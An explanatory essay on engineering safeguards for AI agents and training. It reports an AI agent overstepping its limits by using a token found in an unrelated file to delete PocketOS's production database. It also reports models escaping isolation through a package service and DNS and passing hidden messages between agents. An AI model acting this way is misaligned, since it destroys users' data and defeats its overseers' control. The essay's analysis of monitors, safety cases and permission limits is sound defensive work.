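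Anthropic's freeze comes closest to a real test of the extra month. The company gave its staff time and they found faults in more than a tenth of the environments, as one would expect if haste had been part of the problem. But Anthropic also changed the incentives. Owners could no longer use a flagged environment until it passed certification, so neglecting a fault now had an immediate consequence. The freeze can't show whether the time or the new rule did more.

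Sometimes no better signal exists. When Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests that Anthropic had relied on to rule out automated research, the company surveyed its staff instead. Another month would have let it write better questions, but not observe directly whether the model could replace a researcher over a long period. This explanation works less well for Tesla, which relied on steering-wheel torque when cameras could already track drivers' eyes, and for the supposedly offline tests, where someone could have tried to find a route to the internet. Even without a better signal, a builder can postpone the decision or let less depend on it, but a deadline makes both harder.

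## What prevents the substitution

Engineers in a hurry make fewer bad safety decisions when the system leaves them fewer safety decisions to make. If an AI agent can't reach anything valuable, an engineer who misjudges what it will do causes little damage. Limits that the system enforces therefore come first. Better signals also help, but someone has to find and maintain them. Rules about how a team decides are the most likely to fail, because people have to follow them under pressure.

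### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder described it about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account after recovering the data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

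1. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a token that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway's programming interface (API) accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

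Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could delete volumes. Railway's API checked only that the request was authenticated. A valid token is easier to check than the owner's intent, but it does not show that the owner wants to destroy the data.

Several safeguards could have prevented the loss:

| Safeguard | What happened | Could a stronger version have prevented the loss? |
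|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | The agent disregarded them | Not reliably, because a rule in a prompt is only a hint |
| Limits on the token | It gave access to the whole account | Yes, if it had allowed only domain changes |
| Confirmation | The API did not ask for any | Yes, if the agent could not have confirmed by itself |
| A delay before deletion | 48 hours in Railway's dashboard, none in the API | Yes, because PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
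| Backups | The ones Crane could see disappeared with the volume | Railway's separate copies did restore the data, but not quickly |

Crane writes that every Railway token effectively has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. They may both be right, because Railway let customers limit where a token worked, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the agent. But a token for managing the live service's domains has to work in production, and Abdelwahab does not claim that PocketOS could have prevented such a token from deleting a volume there.

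The two-day delay on deletions is the control most likely to have prevented the loss, because it works regardless of the token's permissions or the agent's assumptions. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have left almost two days to cancel it. Railway already had the delay in its dashboard and has since added it to the API. With the delay, Railway has to store each deleted volume for two extra days, and customers who need data gone immediately have to wait.

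Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup, believing it was the newest usable one. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway restored the data. But 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

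A team can't tell whether a backup works until they have restored data from it. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its main database. GitLab then discovered that its regular database backups had been failing unnoticed. It recovered most of the data from a copy the same engineer had made for another purpose about six hours earlier. A monthly trial restoration takes some staff time and spare storage, and would have exposed the failure.

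When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is another self-report written after the event and may not give the true cause. The choice of safeguard doesn't depend on whether it does. Neither account mentions a deadline, and Abdelwahab attributes the broad token to convenience.

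### Limits that the system enforces

A token for an agent should permit only the operations its task needs, work only where the task takes place, and expire soon afterwards. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a server that lets the user choose in a browser which projects the agent can access. The tokens are short-lived and aren't stored on the user's disk, where an agent could find them.

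The check has to be where the action takes effect. Prisma makes a database tool that refuses an AI agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. But the tool has to detect that an agent is giving the command, and it can get this wrong. An agent could also bypass the tool by sending a request straight to the hosting company, as the agent at PocketOS did. Prisma considers better warnings insufficient and wants a system in which an agent can't start the catastrophic action at all.

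Network isolation is hard to enforce because a sealed environment usually needs some opening for software and data. OpenAI's models found such an opening before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also wrote files to the service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

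OpenAI then put three boundaries around its research models: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the model's work from the computer underneath, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. OpenAI directs teams of its strongest models to keep trying to break through these boundaries. These attempts resemble the sandbox test that Anthropic now asks of its evaluation partners.

Even so, on 20 September a model in training sent a question to an external chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for about another two and a half hours. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

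A second layer is valuable when it fails independently of the first. If each layer fails to stop 10% of escape attempts and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the same flaw defeats both, 10% still get through. PocketOS's data and the backups Crane could see were on the same volume, so a single request deleted both.

OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. But in September most of the delay came while people were investigating the alert, and a faster switch can't shorten that. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless job, but nobody has to decide in the middle of the night whether an alert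 is serious.

### What a digital signature proves

When a system can't enforce a limit, the team needs better evidence. The best evidence of accuracy usually comes from testing on local cases, as the hospitals did when they ran Epic's sepsis model on their own patients. A digital signature is evidence of where something came from.

The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, software reduces it to a short string and uses the private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or its contents are true. A vendor can sign a false accuracy figure, and in October 2026 LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed a malicious version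 of its software.

Some cameras sign each photograph so that a newspaper can check where it came from. In September 2025 a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign an image that it had not captured from a real scene. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates for its cameras' keys. People had taken a valid signature to mean that the picture was authentic, which could be false.

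Of the four tests, a signature mainly helps with the first. It prevents the party being checked from altering someone else's statement, but not from making false statements of its own. It does not help with the second test, whether the statement tracks the harm. A signed date helps with the third only if someone checks the date and checks that the signer hasn't withdrawn the key.

Signatures are most useful together with testing. If a company has tested version 2.1 of a tool and recorded its signature, the company's software can refuse any other version, so the supplier can't replace the tested tool with an untested one. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. Most of the work is in protecting the private keys and replacing them after a theft.

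Buyers also need to know whether a tester is independent, since "independently audited" is itself a label. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for two California bills. One would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Such rules would let buyers check an auditor's status, though a registered auditor can still do poor work.

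### Criteria written before the results

Writing down the criteria before seeing a result makes it harder to find a reason why a disappointing one doesn't count. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Between the two periods, registering the main outcome before the trial became standard. Other things changed too, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

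AI developers have adopted a version of this. Common elements of their safety policies include conditions for halting development and timetables for evaluations (METR, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development.

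A company can still rewrite its own criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after a model, Astra, came near the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI may have good reasons for the rewrite, as Anthropic may have had for changing its thresholds. A company could reduce suspicion about its motives by applying the old criteria to any model it has already begun to test and the new ones only to later models.

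### Stop authority after Columbia

Criteria have little effect unless someone can enforce them against a launch date. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during the launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Official investigators documented schedule pressure at NASA and recommended an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control safety requirements and exceptions to them.

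NASA gave its engineering and safety chiefs more independence, and in June 2006 both opposed the shuttle Discovery's next launch because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. The new arrangement ensured that Griffin heard a clear objection and was accountable for overruling it, but it didn't give either chief the final decision.

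The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about 67%, and NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit.

OpenAI's 2025 framework let its internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject them. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that go further for training runs. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto a run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

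These reviewers are still senior employees of a company with competitors to beat, so they are less independent than the authority the Columbia investigators wanted. Their vetoes also add less protection than they seem to. If three reviewers each independently miss 40% of unsafe runs, only 6.4% will get past all three. (The rates in this paragraph are invented.) But if they all read the same document and it omits the danger, they will probably all miss it. More vetoes also delay more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of safe runs, again independently, about 14% will be held up.

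### Pre-mortems and checklists

Teams can also try to notice more problems before they decide by running a pre-mortem. In this method, from the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave more reasons for an outcome when the researchers described it as certain, but whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. The experiment counted the reasons and did not test whether they were correct. It is nevertheless the source of a claim, often made by advocates, that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes.

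In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other kinds of criticism did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not test whether participants then made better plans. A pre-mortem takes about an hour, so a team can justify one on modest evidence if somebody has the power to act on the results.

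Researchers have studied checklists much more, with conflicting results. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, before and after the province had its hospitals adopt such checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

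Ontario's hospitals reported that their staff nearly always completed the checklist. Critics suspected that many were ticking boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to prompt. A completed checklist is the staff's own report, so a manager who accepts it as proof that the checks took place is making another substitution. An engineering team can avoid some of this by having the system record evidence, such as the result of an attempted connection, instead of asking someone to tick "network isolated".

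### Expiry dates for stopgaps

Teams under deadline often accept a weak signal temporarily. This can be sensible if its use ends. Without an end date, people stop thinking of it as temporary, and the engineer who knew its weaknesses may leave. A team can avoid this by building an end date into the approval gate, so that the signal is no longer enough for approval after that date unless someone decides to extend its use.

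There is little direct evidence on how well time limits work, and they can fail. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the damaged booster seals, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. Each waiver was temporary, but renewing it had become routine. An extension should therefore require something new, such as a fresh measurement or approval from someone outside the team.

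Expiry can also cause harm. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. A gate should warn its owner well before the date and then fail in a tolerable way. An agent whose permission expires, for example, can go back to asking a person.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines several of these measures in one document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also stresses that the argument must be defensible and concern deployment in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

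A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't harm outsiders during training", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that the model has no route to the internet, supported by escape tests. Another might be that if the model finds a route anyway, a monitor will stop it, supported by the monitor's detection rate in trials. The safety case also lists its assumptions, such as that nobody has changed the network since the tests. A reader can then see what the conclusion depends on, which is difficult when a team reports only good benchmark scores.

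OpenAI is moving towards this method. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages in which it contains, tests and monitors its models. During research, models work in isolation. Staff then use a model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The last stage is release to the public. Before each move to the next stage, a model must pass a review of both the model and its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports.

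OpenAI holds that, at the current state of research, it can't count on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. During research it therefore relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it gives the model's own good behaviour more weight only after testing. This limits how much depends on that behaviour before anyone has checked it.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what such a review should contain. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. Another team member has to look for holes in the argument, assess the risk independently and write a dissent,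 and the training team must respond. If a new fact, such as the discovery of a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and has not released evidence of how they work.

Outside reviewers have examined a safety case in which another developer, Google DeepMind, argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found "important gaps and shortcomings" for a decision as serious as deployment, and attributed them more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. The reviewers expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest, but worry that published criticism may discourage developers from sharing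 their cases. If a rule required developers to submit their cases, they could not choose to withhold them.

### Cost, workarounds and paperwork

The most common objection to these controls is that they take time and money, and some do. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives one of the few published figures. A company with a fixed supply of computers would have about a sixth less computing power for its other work if that overhead applied to everything it did. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

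Other controls add little work, like Railway's 48-hour delay, or even save time, as Rust seems to have done in Android's code reviews. To reduce the burden, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run. The same applies to smaller projects, where restricting a token takes a few minutes when a developer creates it but much longer once a dozen programs rely on its wider access.

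Controls can also lead to workarounds. Users who tire of approving an agent's commands write rules that allow nearly everything. The same problem occurs in hospitals where nurses must scan a patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it. Koppel and colleagues (2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround, including scanning spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside, which doesn't confirm that the right patient is in the bed.

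A control that people sometimes evade can still be worth having. Poon and colleagues (2010) compared wards with and without barcode scanning at a large Boston hospital. Errors in giving medicines, excluding mistimed doses, were 41% less frequent with scanning, and potentially harmful errors were about half as frequent. Koppel and colleagues traced many scanning workarounds to practical faults, such as damaged wristbands and unreliable wireless connections. A team that finds a workaround should therefore ask what made the proper procedure difficult before adding another prohibition.

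The most serious objection to safety cases is that they can become paperwork. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence covering the Nimrod fleet. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, as quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

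Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so their work became a "tick-box" exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Their task was to find documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps in its safety, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. They had replaced the question of whether the aircraft was safe with whether they could document that it was. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the review's verdict that the result was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

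Haste doesn't explain the Nimrod failure well, because the safety case took almost four years. In a speech published as Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave mentioned heavier use of the aircraft, reorganisation and funding cuts as part of the background, so it is reasonable to infer that pressure played some role. The case also complicates the argument for outside help. The Ministry had paid one company to write the safety case and another, QinetiQ, to advise on it independently, and neither company caught the danger.

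Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". It said they should be short and proportionate, and that people who know the system should produce them. Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that building one could be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude. A procedure can support the better attitude by requiring people to look for problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist on which developers record whether they have sought evidence against their own safety claim. OpenAI's written dissent has the same purpose.

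Dissent and review could also become formalities. Teams can check by counting how often dissent changes a decision, or how often reviewers find a flaw that someone planted in the document. If 20 dissents in a row change nothing, the safety cases may be excellent or the dissenters may have stopped trying. A planted flaw would help distinguish the two.

### One gate under the four tests

Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its cloud storage. The agent may delete any volume tagged "temporary" without asking. An engineer chose the tag two days before launch because it was already there. The storage manager now reviews the gate and has staff examine 200 tagged volumes picked at random. Three contain data that someone still needs. (The company and all its numbers are invented.)

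| Test | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Can the checked party set the signal? | Yes. The agent can add tags, so it can give itself permission | Only staff can add the tag |
| Does it track the harm here? | Mostly. The tag was wrong for 3 of 200 volumes | Repeat the audit every six months |
| Is it current? | No. All three volumes were temporary at first, and people later began to rely on them | The tag expires after 60 days unless its owner renews it |
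| Are the remaining errors tolerable? | Not while deletion is immediate | Delay deletion and test that staff can restore a volume |

The expected-cost rule shows how much the last change matters. Suppose losing needed data is 400 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, which counts as one unit of harm. Of the 200 volumes in the sample, 3 held needed data. Deleting all 200 without asking would do 3 × 400 = 1,200 units of harm, while asking about every volume would do 197, so the agent should ask. If a delay lets staff recover the data, a wrong deletion might be only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary question. Deleting all 200 without asking would then do 30 units of harm, less than the 197 from asking, so the agent can go ahead.

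Three errors in 200 gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. With immediate deletion the agent should ask even at 0.3%, and with the delay it can proceed even at 4.3%, so the manager doesn't need a larger audit before deciding.

The manager first proposes a 30-day delay before deletion, but one of the three volumes holds figures that the finance team opens only once a quarter. The delay could end before anyone noticed they were missing, so the manager sets it at 100 days. The agent's token lets it schedule a deletion but not shorten the delay or touch the backups.

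The manager also decides in advance when the agent must stop deleting without asking. The agent deletes about 400 volumes a quarter, so staff should need to restore about six at the audited rate. If they restore more than 12, the agent has to ask before deleting any volume until someone finds out why. The storage manager can suspend the agent at any time without the approval of the team that built it. If nobody repeats the audit within six months, the agent's permission to delete without asking expires.
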